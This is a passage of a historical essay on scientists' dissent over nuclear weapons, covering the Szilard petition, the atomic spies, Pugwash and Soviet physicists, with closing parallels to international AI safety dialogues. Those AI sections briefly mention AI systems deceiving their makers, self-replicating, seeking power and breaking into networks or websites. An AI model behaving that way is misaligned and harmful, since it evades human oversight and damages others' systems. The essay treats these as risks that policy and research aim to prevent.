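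The first draft, *Leo Szilard's Petition to the President* (1945), is dated 3 July and drew 59 signatures in Chicago. Szilard rewrote it to win broader support. The version he submitted, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (1945), is dated 17 July, the day after the Trinity test.

| | 3 July | 17 July |
|---|---|---|
| Request to Truman | No atomic bombs "in the present phase of the war" | No atomic bombs unless Japan knows the detailed surrender terms and has refused them; even then, a decision that weighs the moral responsibilities |
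| Bombing of cities | Atomic bombs as a means of "ruthless annihilation"; American air raids on Japan compared with German raids on England | Both passages gone |
| Future danger | A precedent for devastation on an unimaginable scale | The same, plus rival powers holding bombs without control |
| America's position | No separate argument | A lead in atomic power brings an "obligation of restraint" |
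| Signatures | 59 | 70, including Szilard's |

Compton later claimed that the first draft of the petition had rejected the bomb outright and that Szilard had to reverse himself to find signers. Kirstein denies this and finds the two versions much the same in substance, since both allowed the bomb's use if Japan refused published terms. He is right that neither was absolute, but the first draft mentions this exception only in the body, and its closing request simply asks that the bomb not be used for the time being. The second version includes the exception in the request itself, which gave Truman an easier condition to meet.

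Truman came close to meeting the petition's condition. On 26 July the Allies published surrender terms in the Potsdam Declaration and threatened "prompt and utter destruction", without mentioning an atomic bomb, and Japan did not accept. It is debatable whether the terms were "in detail", since they left the emperor's future unclear. None of the Chicago petitioners had asked for a promise to keep him. Neither draft of the petition proposed a demonstration of the bomb, although later writers often credited Szilard with proposing one.

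Szilard made his moral argument most openly in *Szilard petition, cover letter* (1945), which went out with the first draft of the petition. Many Americans blamed ordinary Germans for not protesting against their government's crimes, even though protest would have endangered their lives. Szilard argued that the project's scientists could protest without that danger and so had less excuse for silence. He admitted that the chance of success might be small, but he still wanted many scientists to go "clearly and unmistakably on record".

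The seventy signers were a minority of the laboratory. They included Eugene Wigner, a leading reactor physicist, and many junior chemists, biologists and research assistants. Of the seven members of Franck's committee, only Szilard and Nickson signed. The other five had opposed a surprise attack in a confidential report, but they may not have wanted to sign a moral appeal, or one that did not mention a demonstration.

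### Oak Ridge and Los Alamos

Wigner took the petition to Oak Ridge, the project's site in Tennessee. Eighteen scientists there supported it with a new final paragraph calling for convincing warnings to Japan that it would face a new weapon if it refused to surrender. Two others, George Parker and D. S. Ballantine, wrote a counterpetition accusing Szilard of endangering secrecy. They claimed to share the feelings of people with "sons and daughters in the foxholes", and predicted that future generations would see the bomb as an ordinary weapon. The army soon stopped the petition from circulating at Oak Ridge, saying it implied that a usable bomb existed.

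The petition never circulated at Los Alamos. Szilard had asked Teller to collect signatures, and Teller consulted Oppenheimer, who told him that scientists had no business applying political pressure and knew too little to do so. Teller refused Szilard's request. In *Edward Teller’s Reply to Szilard’s Request* (1945), he wrote that he had worked on the bomb because the problems interested him, and that "no amount of protesting or fiddling with politics will save our souls". He did not believe anyone could outlaw one particular weapon. He thought the best hope was to convince people that the next war would be fatal, and that for this purpose using the bomb in combat "might even be the best thing".

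Teller also wrote what he would do if Szilard convinced him, but transcriptions differ. In one, he would "quit working" but hardly start protesting, while in Wellerstein's he would "keep working". The first fits better with the preceding sentences, where Teller wrote that a sense of duty could keep him out of such work but not draw him into it. If that reading is correct, Teller thought that a person who came to believe the work was wrong should leave rather than stay and protest.

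Teller told an interviewer much later that he was ashamed of having let Oppenheimer talk him out of the right intention. But his letter to Szilard shows little sign that Oppenheimer had overruled him, and he sent Oppenheimer a copy with a note saying he believed they agreed on the main points. In his memoirs, Teller concluded that Szilard was right about the scientists' special responsibility and Oppenheimer about their ignorance of politics.

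### How the petition failed to reach Truman

Army rules required Szilard to use official channels. On 19 July he gave Compton the petition, with the signed copy in a separate envelope, to be seen only by people authorised to open the president's mail. Compton passed it to Colonel Kenneth Nichols, a deputy of General Groves. Knebel and Bailey's *Secret Revealed After 18 Years*, drawing on files opened to them in the early 1960s, reported that Nichols sent the papers from Chicago and Oak Ridge to Groves on 25 July and urged him to forward them to the president with comments. Groves held them until 1 August, when he sent them to Stimson's office. Officials there decided that forwarding them would serve "no useful purpose" while Truman was abroad. Truman returned on 7 August, the day after the bombing of Hiroshima.

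Groves's delay was deliberate or at least convenient, but it probably did not change the outcome. The army had issued the order to use the bombs on the same day that Nichols wrote to Groves. People with far better access had also failed. General George Marshall, the army chief of staff, had urged that Japan receive adequate warning. Ralph Bard, the navy's under secretary and a member of the Interim Committee, proposed a warning, talks, an assurance about the emperor and a wait of only two or three days. Since Bard failed from inside the committee, a petition with seventy signatures was unlikely to succeed.

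Szilard had also underestimated the risk of signing. His letter of 4 July promised that protest carried no danger to life or liberty. That same day, Groves wrote to Winston Churchill's science adviser, Lord Cherwell, looking for evidence to use against Szilard, according to *Groves Seeks Evidence against Szilard*. Nothing came of it. Officials later compiled lists of the signers that rated each as "Important" or "Not Important" and often recorded when they had left the project. Gene Dannen, who published the lists' details alongside Szilard's petition, infers that the lists were meant for retaliation. Kirstein finds no evidence of a purge but sees continuing surveillance. Most of the signers did not work on weapons after the war, some because they could not get a clearance and others because they did not want to.

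### The Chicago poll

Compton also asked the chemist Farrington Daniels to find out how many scientists agreed with Szilard. Section chiefs showed some of their staff five numbered options, and each person put the number of their choice in an envelope. Daniels counted 150 votes (*Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists*, 1945).

| Option | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Use the bomb in the militarily most effective way to bring prompt surrender at least cost to American forces | 23 | 15% |
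| 2. Give a military demonstration in Japan, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
| 3. Give an experimental demonstration in the United States with Japanese representatives present, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
| 4. Make a public experimental demonstration but withhold military use | 16 | 11% |
| 5. Keep the weapon as secret as possible and do not use it in this war | 3 | 2% |

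The result depends on what the 69 people who chose "military demonstration" understood it to mean. It could have meant an explosion over an empty stretch of Japan, an attack on a naval base, or the destruction of one city before the others. Kirstein notes that officials often used the phrase as a euphemism for bombing civilian and military targets together. On that reading, the 61% who voted for options 1 and 2 supported something like Hiroshima. On the mildest reading, only the 15% who chose option 1 did.

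The options also combined several questions, so people could add up the results to support the conclusion they preferred. Options 1 to 3 all allowed eventual military use, and together they received 87% of the votes. Options 2 to 4 all required some demonstration first, and together they received 83%. According to *Unexpected Opposition*, someone manipulated the results to produce the 87% figure. The arithmetic is correct, but the figure counts people who wanted Japan to have another chance to surrender as supporters of using the bomb.

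The petitioners wanted surrender terms published before any attack, but no option in the vote offered this. The date of the vote is also unclear. Daniels gave it as Thursday 18 July, but the 18th was a Wednesday, and the nearest Thursdays fall on either side of the Trinity test. A vote taken before the test would be weaker evidence of what people thought about a weapon they knew worked.

### What the scientists knew

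Skill in physics gives nobody special authority over war policy, as Oppenheimer and Teller both said. Teller added that the accident of having built the bomb should not give its makers a voice in how it was used. He thought that decision belonged to the people as a whole, and that the scientists' task was to make the facts public.

Szilard answered that the people could not decide because the government had not told them that the bomb existed. He argued that those who had worked on it were "a sample of the population" and that they alone could form an opinion. He was claiming that the scientists could stand in for citizens who did not know about the bomb, which required no expertise in war. Teller's proposal to inform the public first and let it decide was attractive, but he expected the facts to be released only when the military situation allowed, which in practice meant after the bomb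 was dropped.

The scientists were a poor sample, though. They had chosen to work on the bomb, and few of them were waiting to invade Japan. They also didn't know all the facts. Makhijani found that officials had discussed and apparently rejected Germany as a first target as early as May 1943, while scientists working to beat Germany were unaware of this. John Simpson, a Chicago group leader who signed the petition, couldn't recall the scientists discussing targets until well into 1945. Nor had they seen the invasion plans or Japan's intercepted diplomatic messages.

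The Franck Report's forecasts were good where they rested on physics and weaker elsewhere. The committee was right about how soon a rival could build a bomb, which Groves got badly wrong. It doubted that the first bombs would break Japan's will to fight, but Japan surrendered within days of Nagasaki. Historians still argue about how much the bombs contributed compared with the Soviet declaration of war. The committee also suspected that Americans would not support the attack, but a Gallup poll in August 1945 found that 85% approved.

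Officials could reasonably discount some of the scientists' advice because of these errors, but the scientists still had reason to give it. Szilard and his co-signers asked Truman to hear them and then decide. They were entitled to that even if they were wrong about Japan. It was enough that they knew something relevant that he might not hear from anyone else, such as the speed of a coming arms race.

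### Voice and exit

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman distinguished two responses to an organisation that is going wrong. Members can leave, which he called exit, or stay and try to change it, which he called voice. He thought voice usually works better when those in charge believe members might leave. He also saw how people persuade themselves to stay, because the worse the organisation behaves, the more each doubter believes that only her presence prevents something worse. Her superiors can then point to her as proof that they have heard the other side.

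The Chicago scientists could protest, but threatening to resign would have given them almost no leverage. Their work on the bomb was over, so all seventy signers could have resigned in July without delaying it. The people who could have delayed it worked at Los Alamos, and Oppenheimer kept the petition from them. Rotblat had already left the laboratory, alone and in silence. Resigning had its limits too, as Franck knew. In 1933 he had publicly resigned his professorship at Göttingen in protest at the Nazis' dismissal of Jewish academics, an honourable act that did not save his colleagues' jobs.

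Arguing inside a project satisfies a duty to object only if a person says what she really thinks to someone who can act on it, while there is still time. If that fails, she must then decide whether to try another route or stop doing the work. Someone who sends a memorandum, hears nothing and returns contentedly to the same task has mostly eased her own conscience. She can guard against this by deciding in advance what she will do if nobody listens.

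Szilard does well by this standard. Within a few months he tried Roosevelt, Byrnes, the Franck committee and the petition, and each time one approach failed he looked for another. But the group as a whole acted late. Germany's defeat had been likely since the winter, yet Franck's committee did not report until ten days after the Interim Committee had decided. By July, Szilard valued the petition partly as a record. Teller was criticizing this in his remark about saving souls, and the criticism would have been fair if the record had been of no further use to anyone.

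### The campaign of 1945–46

In October 1945 the War Department backed the May-Johnson bill, which would have allowed military officers to run atomic energy and set long prison terms for breaches of secrecy. Oppenheimer, Fermi and Lawrence endorsed it, but many younger scientists objected. In November, groups from Chicago, Oak Ridge, Los Alamos and New York formed the Federation of Atomic Scientists, which soon became the Federation of American Scientists. They lobbied for civilian control, and Senator Brien McMahon introduced a rival bill in December.

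In January 1946 Rabinowitch asked the army to declassify the Franck Report. According to Wellerstein, the officer who relayed the request thought its purpose was to show that scientists had recognised the political problems before the bombs fell. The army agreed after making eight changes, several of them to purely political passages. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, which Rabinowitch had helped to found, published the edited report in May. On 1 August Truman signed McMahon's bill, which gave control of atomic energy to a civilian Atomic Energy Commission.

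Many of the same people had failed a year earlier with arguments at least as good. In July 1945 they had about three weeks to reverse a decision already made. The later bill had to pass through committees and two chambers, which gave them ten months. Secrecy had also limited them to appealing to a few offices. After Hiroshima the government published an official account of the project, and scientists could speak to newspapers, churches and clubs, much as AI employees could address the public in 2026 with a letter on pacing. The biggest change was in their access to officials. The petition had depended on Compton, Nichols and Groves to pass it on, but none of them could stop a senator from inviting a physicist to testify. The scientists' words also carried more weight because many were leaving the laboratories for universities and the government needed some of them to stay.

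They were also asking for less, since politicians could more easily reconsider who should run a peacetime agency than whether to hold back a weapon that might end a war. To pass the bill, its supporters accepted a military liaison committee and strict secrecy rules. The international control that Franck's committee had thought most important never came, because the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on it. The new civilian commission went on to build a much larger nuclear arsenal.

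## Theodore Hall and the Pugwash conferences

The Chicago petitioners appealed to their own president, while other physicists put humanity before their country and acted on that loyalty in very different ways. At Los Alamos, Theodore Hall and Klaus Fuchs secretly gave the design of the plutonium bomb to the Soviet Union. In the 1950s, Joseph Rotblat and the philosopher Bertrand Russell helped start the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed arms control with their governments' knowledge.

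### What Hall and Fuchs passed on

Hall was a Harvard physics student when the Manhattan Project hired him at 18. He reached Los Alamos in January 1944, and by that summer, with the German army in retreat, he had begun to worry that the bomb's real target would be the Soviet Union, according to The Nation. In October, on leave in New York, he gave a report on the laboratory to Sergei Kurnakov, a journalist who worked for Soviet intelligence. Late that year he gave his former roommate, Saville Sax, a written description of implosion, which sets off a plutonium bomb by squeezing its core with ordinary explosives. The Los Angeles Times' *Spy Suspect Says He Feared Nuke ‘Monopoly’ in 1944* reports that Joseph Albright and Marcia Kunstel, who wrote a book on the case, say this was the first the Soviets heard of implosion. Hall later passed on a detailed account of the plutonium bomb.

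Fuchs was a German Communist who had fled the Nazis and become a British subject. He started spying in Britain in 1941, three years before he came to Los Alamos. As a senior theorist working on implosion, he knew more than Hall, and in June 1945 he gave a courier a full description of the bomb, including its main dimensions. Neither man knew that the other was spying.

American codebreakers later deciphered wartime Soviet cables that exposed both men. Fuchs confessed in January 1950, and a British court gave him 14 years, the maximum for passing secrets to a country that had been an ally. He served nine, then resumed his career in East Germany. The FBI questioned Hall in 1951 but lacked the evidence to charge him, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Theodore Hall; Gave Secrets to Soviets* (1999). Using the cables in court would have revealed that the Americans had broken the code. The journalist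 Dave Lindorff argues in The Nation that the Air Force also obstructed the case to protect Hall's brother Edward, its leading missile engineer. Hall became a biophysicist, moved to Cambridge in England and died there in 1999. The United States executed Julius and Ethel Rosenberg, whose spy ring had passed on far less about the bomb, so the punishments bore little relation to the harm.

### What the secrets were worth

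The bomb that the Soviet Union tested in 1949 was a close copy of the Nagasaki bomb. David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) reports estimates that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without the spies. Soviet physicists had their own lighter, more powerful design, which they tested in 1951. The project's pace also depended on finding uranium and building reactors, which a bomb design did little to speed up.

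Hall's share of the two or three years is harder to judge. The Independent's *Obituary* ranks him second only to Fuchs among the atomic spies. Much of his information duplicated Fuchs's, but a second source was useful because Lavrenty Beria, who ran the Soviet project, suspected the Americans were feeding him false designs. Hall believed he was breaking the American monopoly, but Fuchs would probably have broken it without him.

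These dates limit how much credit the spies can have for the peace that followed. According to ScheerPost's *The Un-Oppenheimer* (2024), Lindorff's book on Hall credits Hall and Fuchs with bringing about mutually assured destruction, in which neither side dares to attack because the other could destroy it in return. But the Soviet Union would have had the bomb by about 1952 anyway, so they can take credit only for what its early arrival changed. The main event of those years was the Korean War. A defender can argue that the Soviet bomb made Truman more reluctant to use atomic weapons there. But according to a Soviet record of Stalin's talks with Kim Il Sung in April 1950, Stalin cited the new bomb as a reason the Americans were unlikely to intervene, so its early arrival may also have helped to start the war.

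### Hall's argument

In written statements to Albright and Kunstel in 1997, Hall said he had worried about "an American monopoly of atomic weapons if there should be a postwar depression", because he feared that hard times might bring an aggressive government to power. He gave a different reason in 1944, according to Kurnakov's report. In the version in Spartacus Educational's *Theodore Hall*, he said that no country except the Soviet Union "could be entrusted with such a terrible thing". Kurnakov may have written what Moscow wanted to read. If he quoted Hall correctly, though, Hall was taking the Soviet side, since someone who objects to monopolies as such has no reason to trust one power above the rest. In 1997 Hall admitted that he had been wrong about the nature of the Soviet state, but he still thought his younger self "had the right end of the stick".

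Hall's argument against a nuclear monopoly does not depend on trusting Stalin. A state with the only bomb can threaten others without fear of retaliation, and a second nuclear power would restrain it. Gusterson (2023) observes that this reasoning made Hall a "realist" in the language of today's nuclear debates, closer to Henry Kissinger than to the scientists who tried to prevent mutual assured destruction.

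Hall's evidence was thin. The depression never came, and the United States did not use the bomb again during its four years of monopoly. He couldn't have known in 1944 how events would turn out, and Groves's remark about subduing the Soviets shows that the worry had some basis. But he could have known more about the Soviet Union, because Western newspapers had covered Stalin's show trials and his 1939 pact with Hitler. Someone about to give a dictator such a weapon has at least as strong a duty to check their beliefs as someone who helps build it.

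He also had no control over what Stalin did with the design. Rotblat had set a condition that Groves never accepted, but Hall's position was even weaker because he couldn't take back information once he had given it. Soviet citizens had no vote or free press to restrain their government.

Even with better evidence, leaving a decision of this size to one person's judgement creates a statistical problem, which the philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg (2016) call the "unilateralist's curse". Suppose that 100 people could pass on a secret, that doing so would be a mistake, and that each has a 2% chance of wrongly concluding that it is right. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one of them goes ahead is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. Los Alamos employed thousands of people, and at least four of them gave secrets to the Soviets. The philosophers advise anyone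 in this position to consider what others with the same information and aims would decide, and to give that judgement great weight.

Many of Hall's colleagues would have agreed with part of what he wanted, since even Oppenheimer's panel later favoured telling the Soviet Union that the bomb existed. Hall wrote that he had at first meant "just to inform them of the existence of the A-bomb project" in one brief meeting. If he had stopped there, he would still have broken the law but done little more than his seniors later recommended. Very few of them would have approved of handing over the design. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, he kept passing information after the war, this time about the hydrogen bomb, which goes well beyond ending a monopoly.

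The best defense of Hall is that a handful of people had also chosen the monopoly. Roosevelt and Churchill decided to keep the bomb from their Soviet ally without asking their legislatures or voters, who did not know it existed. If it is wrong for one person to settle the balance of power for everyone, some of the same criticism applies to them. But they held elected office, and a successor could have reversed their policy of secrecy, whereas nobody could take the design back from Stalin. There is also no sign that Hall tried a lawful route before he went to Kurnakov.

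### Bohr's open world

Niels Bohr tried that approach the same year. After escaping from occupied Denmark, he joined the British scientists on the project and concluded that Britain and the United States should tell the Soviet Union about the bomb before it was ready, withhold the technical details, and open talks on international control. He reasoned that the Soviets would find out anyway, and that telling them early would show good faith and keep the discovery from looking like a threat.

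In the spring of 1944 Bohr received a letter from the Soviet physicist Pyotr Kapitza inviting him to Moscow. He showed it to British intelligence and cleared his friendly, uninformative answer with them. He met Churchill in May but failed to persuade him. He then met Roosevelt in August, and Roosevelt seemed encouraging. In September the two leaders rejected his proposal and agreed to make sure he leaked nothing to the Russians.

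Stalin already knew of the project from his spies, so the secrecy did little to protect it and showed him that his allies were hiding something. It is doubtful that he would have accepted international control. Bohr broadened the idea in a 1950 open letter to the United Nations, which called for an "open world" where people and information could move freely across borders. Each state could then see what the others were building and would have less reason to race. Bohr was asking Stalin to give up the secrecy his rule depended on, and American officials did not want to give up theirs either.

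Bohr and Hall both thought that the Soviet Union should know about the bomb. But Bohr left the decision to his governments, and they refused. Anyone who follows his example must expect to be overruled, possibly when she is right.

### Loyalty to humanity and to a state

Nuclear weapons make a good case for internationalist loyalty, because they endanger people who have no vote in the countries that build them. A scientist who considers only her fellow citizens' interests ignores those people. States also can't easily claim to own the knowledge, since scientists in several countries had worked out the physics of fission.

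The first objection to sharing secrets out of loyalty to humanity is that a researcher with a security clearance has promised to keep them, usually in exchange for access she would not otherwise have had, and her colleagues rely on that promise. She also owes something to the citizens who pay for and depend on their country's defence. Humanity has no office that can instruct or correct her, so in practice loyalty to humanity can mean loyalty to her own opinion of what is good for it, as it did for Hall. And if only scientists in open societies act on the principle, closed states gain secrets without giving up any of their own.

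These objections are strong when a scientist gives secrets to a foreign government. They are much weaker when she refuses to help her own state dominate others, or discusses shared dangers with foreign colleagues without revealing secrets. A promise to protect particular information does not oblige her to want her country to win an arms race.

### The manifesto and the first conference

Bertrand Russell made the case for this more modest internationalism in London on 9 July 1955, with Rotblat in the chair. The Russell–Einstein Manifesto warned that a war with hydrogen bombs might end the human race. Its eleven signatories, nearly all of them scientists, claimed to speak "as human beings" and not as members of any nation or creed. They urged governments to settle disputes peacefully and called on scientists to meet and assess the danger. Einstein had signed about a week before his death. Frédéric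 Joliot-Curie, a French Communist, and Leopold Infeld, from Poland, also signed, but nobody from the Soviet Union did.

The meeting took place in July 1957 at Pugwash, a village in Nova Scotia where the industrialist Cyrus Eaton had offered his house and money. Twenty-two people came from ten countries, including seven Americans, three Soviets and one Chinese physicist. Leo Szilard and Eugene Rabinowitch, both from the Franck committee, attended. Rotblat ran the Pugwash organisation for its first 16 years, and the two shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995.

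A few working rules made it possible for the two sides to talk:

- Participants came as individuals and did not represent their governments.
- Discussions were private, and nobody outside could learn who had said what.
- The conference could publish a statement, but participants could also explore an idea without committing anyone to it.
- Nobody had to reveal classified information, because the subject was what treaties could achieve and how each side could verify them.

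A physicist could therefore float a compromise that a diplomat could not, since a diplomat's remark might count as an official concession.

### Whether Pugwash changed policy

The political scientist Matthew Evangelista used Soviet archives and interviews to trace these contacts in *Unarmed Forces* (1999). He found that the contacts influenced Soviet policy several times, most clearly when a Soviet scientist could take an argument directly to the leadership. The Soviet system made such access rare, but a leader who was persuaded could change policy quickly.

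Inspection was the main obstacle to a ban on nuclear tests. American officials wanted visits to Soviet territory to tell underground explosions from earthquakes, and Soviet officials feared spying. At a Pugwash conference in London in September 1962, American and Soviet scientists proposed sealed automatic seismic stations, or "black boxes", to reduce the need for visits. Pugwash kept the subject under discussion, and this proposal, its best known, changed the Soviet negotiating position. That December, Nikita Khrushchev offered to accept three of the stations. The two governments still could not agree on the number of inspections, and the treaty they signed in August 1963 left underground tests legal, so it did not include the black boxes.

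The case that scientists influenced the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty is stronger. In January 1964, at a Pugwash conference in Udaipur, India, the Americans Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann argued that missile defences would make the arms race worse, because each side would build more missiles to overwhelm the other's defences. Their Soviet listeners thought this was backwards, since a defensive weapon kills nobody. As late as June 1967, the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, rejected the American argument at a summit. Soviet and American scientists kept meeting, in Pugwash and in a smaller joint study group, and by 1972 the Soviet government had agreed to limit each country to two defended sites. Evangelista credits these conversations with a large part in the change. But Soviet missile defences were also expensive and worked badly, and the United States had begun to build its own. The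 scientists probably gave Soviet officials an argument to justify a retreat that cost and technical failure had already made attractive.

Critics in the West thought the conferences one-sided from the start. The Communist Party's Central Committee approved the Soviet delegates and their instructions, and a US Senate subcommittee's staff analysis in 1961 treated Pugwash as a vehicle for Soviet propaganda. American participants could attack their own government's policy in the newspapers, while the Soviets could not. This is a good reason to discount a Soviet delegate's public statements, but a weaker reason to stop talking to him, because a delegate who reports to the Central Committee can also carry an argument back to it. The Soviet position on missile defence moved towards the one the Americans had presented at Udaipur, and the delegates' instructions do not explain that change.

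### Scientists' meetings on AI

The closest equivalent to the Pugwash conferences for AI is the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between senior scientists from China and the West. Its signatories include Andrew Yao, a dean at Tsinghua University in Beijing, and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Canada-based pioneers of neural networks. All three have won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize.

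| Meeting | Main point of the statement |
|---|---|
| Oxford, 2023 | A call for global action on AI safety |
| Beijing, 2024 | Red lines that no AI developer should cross |
| Venice, 2024 | AI safety as a "global public good" that needs international cooperation |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | The risk of misalignment, meaning AI systems that pursue aims their makers did not intend |

The summaries come from IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*. The Beijing red lines would rule out systems that can copy or improve themselves without human approval, seek power or deceive their creators. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* describes how states might enforce these red lines. Developers would have to show their own country's authorities that a system will not cross a red line, and countries could refuse market access to anyone who ignored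 global standards.

The statements show that eminent scientists in rival countries can agree on what would be dangerous. There is no evidence yet that they have affected policy in a way comparable to the change in Soviet thinking on missile defence. Pugwash had more to offer officials on verification, because seismologists could calculate how large an explosion had to be for a station to detect it. Nobody has an equally reliable test for whether a model is deceiving its makers. The best-known signatories are professors, who can speak freely but may not have seen the laboratories' unreleased models. Researchers inside the laboratories have seen them, so their employers and governments restrict what they can tell foreign colleagues.

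### The official US–China dialogue

In late September 2026, during President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the US and China agreed to set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are nearly identical except that the White House wrote "Super Intelligence" where the Chinese State Council wrote "AI". Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) gave November as the date of the next round of talks.

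The incident channel is the more concrete part. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggested that one trigger for using it might be an AI agent breaking into websites in either country. He pointed out that each government must first require its own companies to report such incidents, and that the two must then agree on how serious an incident has to be to qualify. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the modest results of the September summit might already be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow.

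Later events supported his caution. On 10 November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the US and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Nine days later Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, where by Bessent's account they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has said how it would monitor compliance. The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) reports that Trump rejected "any form of globalist regulation" on the day of the meeting. The US had tightened its chip export rules days earlier.

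For a researcher who thinks the other side needs to know about a danger, the channel is still better than anything available in 1944, when Bohr had to seek out Churchill and Roosevelt in person to argue for telling the Soviets. An engineer who sees a dangerous incident can now report it to her employer or her government, and the government has an agreed way to pass on a warning. She can't make the government use it, and an incident that her company never reports won't reach the channel.

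### What a researcher may share

US law lets American researchers discuss a fair amount with Chinese colleagues, mostly work that is public or soon will be.

| Material | General position in US law |
|---|---|
| Published papers, public test results | Free to discuss |
| Basic research meant for publication | Usually free, unless a sponsor or contract restricts it |
| A company's unpublished methods, code or model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) | Only with the company's consent, and export rules may also apply |
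| Export-controlled technology, such as some advanced chip designs | Only with a licence, where the rules require one for China |
| Classified information | Only through an exchange that the government has authorised |

Export rules can apply even when nothing leaves the country. If an engineer in California explains controlled technology to a colleague who is a Chinese citizen, the law can treat the conversation as an export to China, unless the colleague is a US permanent resident. Stealing trade secrets to benefit a foreign government carries up to 15 years in prison, giving one defence secrets can carry a life sentence or, in some cases, death, and a good motive is not a legal defence to either charge.

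Travel rules narrow the opportunities further. Americans with security clearances generally need approval before private trips abroad, and some Chinese researchers need permission to leave their country. Pugwash worked around similar limits by getting governments to let particular people attend, which gave those governments a say in who came.

Safety research is the hardest to place in the table. A researcher who explains how her test led a model to break into a network helps foreign colleagues test their own models, and may also teach them how to carry out the attack. She can usually discuss the general design of the test once her employer has published it. The working details should go through the exchange between governments that Bessent described, if it takes place.

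## Soviet physicists under Stalin and after

Hall and Fuchs sent secrets to a government that could imprison or shoot the physicists who worked for it. Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet bomb project, saw the spies' reports but could not tell his colleagues about them. Instead he suggested the ideas at seminars as promising lines of research, according to a summary of Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* by Carnegie Corporation (1995). Pyotr Kapitsa, Lev Landau and Andrei Sakharov all worked on the project for a time, and each dealt with the state differently.

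### Kapitsa's quarrel with Beria

Kapitsa (also spelled Kapitza) was the physicist who invited Bohr to Moscow. In 1934, after 13 years of working in Cambridge, he visited home, and Soviet officials told him he could not go back. The government built him an institute in Moscow. In April 1938 the secret police arrested Landau, who worked there, and Kapitsa wrote to Stalin the same day. A year later he vouched for Landau to Lavrenty Beria, the head of the secret police, and Beria released Landau.

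After Hiroshima, Stalin put Beria in charge of a committee to build the bomb. Only two of its nine members, Kurchatov and Kapitsa, were scientists (Kozhevnikov 1991, *Piotr Kapitza and Stalin's government*). On 3 October 1945 Kapitsa complained to Stalin that Beria did not respect scientists, and asked to leave the project. He asked again in a letter of 25 November, comparing Beria to a conductor who waves the baton but doesn't understand the score. In a postscript he said he wanted Beria to see the letter.

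Stalin released Kapitsa in December. Beria wanted to arrest him, but Stalin refused and promised to remove him instead. In August 1946, after a commission had condemned Kapitsa's method of producing oxygen, Stalin dismissed him from his institute. Kapitsa did what research he could at his country house until after Stalin's death in 1953.

Many people in the West believed that Kapitsa had refused on principle to build nuclear weapons. Khrushchev's memoirs, excerpted in Time, seem to support this, since he recalled that Kapitsa would not do military research. But the reason Kapitsa gave him was that scientists, like artists, want people to talk about their work. Holloway, reviewing Kapitsa's letters in The New York Review of Books, found no objection in them to a Soviet bomb. Kapitsa disliked Beria's management and the policy of copying the Americans when the Soviet Union might find a cheaper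 and quicker way. Kozhevnikov suspects that Kapitsa threatened to resign to gain more power. In the November letter, Kapitsa proposed that administrators' orders require a scientist's signature.

Kapitsa's letters can't settle whether he had a moral objection to the Soviet bomb, because nobody could safely express one to Stalin. But if he was hiding such an objection, he had no need to recommend a two-year plan for building the plants. He had also used the same method in 1943, when he complained to Stalin about the body that made his oxygen equipment and within a month was running a new department that replaced it. Kozhevnikov's reading is therefore plausible, but Holloway's is safer because it relies only on what Kapitsa wrote.

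Accounts also differ on how severely Kapitsa was punished for opting out of bomb work. The Federation of American Scientists says he spent seven years under house arrest, and claims that only he could opt out without dire consequences. Yet he held a university post until January 1950, and probably lost it for missing the celebrations of Stalin's seventieth birthday.

### Landau does what he must

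Landau had spent a year in prison and knew what the police could do to a physicist. They had shot his former colleague Lev Shubnikov in 1937, as *The life and fate of a Soviet physicist* recounts in Physics Today. Landau's group did calculations for the first Soviet atomic bomb and then, by hand, for the first Soviet hydrogen bomb. The government gave him prizes and its highest civil title.

The Bukovsky Archive's *Landau on Hungary and Bolshevik fascism* (2017) contains an English version of a December 1957 KGB report on Lev Landau's private remarks. He called himself "an educated slave". In 1952 he meant to do as little bomb work as possible, and thought that a reasonable person should keep away from it but refuse very carefully. In January 1953 he told a friend that he would have kept to pure science if his passport had not recorded his ethnicity. Landau was Jewish, and that month *Pravda*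 accused a group of mostly Jewish doctors of plotting to murder Soviet leaders. Secret work gave him some influence.

Khalatnikov, a physicist who worked on the bomb with Landau, recalled that after Stalin died in March 1953, Landau said he no longer feared him and would not do this work again. When officials tried to bring Landau back in 1955, he politely talked them out of it. He agreed to discuss such problems now and then, but told an informer that no discussions would take place.

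The KGB's evidence came from informers and hidden microphones. Landau had no reason to put on an act for a hidden microphone, but informers may have embellished their accounts, and nobody has verified the translation. The same report says that he carried out specific tasks in good faith, so doing as little as possible probably meant accepting few tasks rather than doing them badly. It also links his withdrawal to a wish to travel abroad, so conscience was at most one of his motives.

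### Sakharov's long turn

Sakharov turned down the bomb project in 1946 and again in 1947 without being punished. He refused because he wanted to stay in fundamental physics with his mentor, Igor Tamm, according to the American Institute of Physics' *From Graduate Studies to Bomb Design*, and his reasons had nothing to do with weapons. In 1948 the government assigned Tamm's group to the hydrogen bomb, and "nobody bothered to ask my consent", Sakharov wrote, as quoted in sakharov.space's *«The Installation» and The Hydrogen Bomb. Against Nuclear Testing*.

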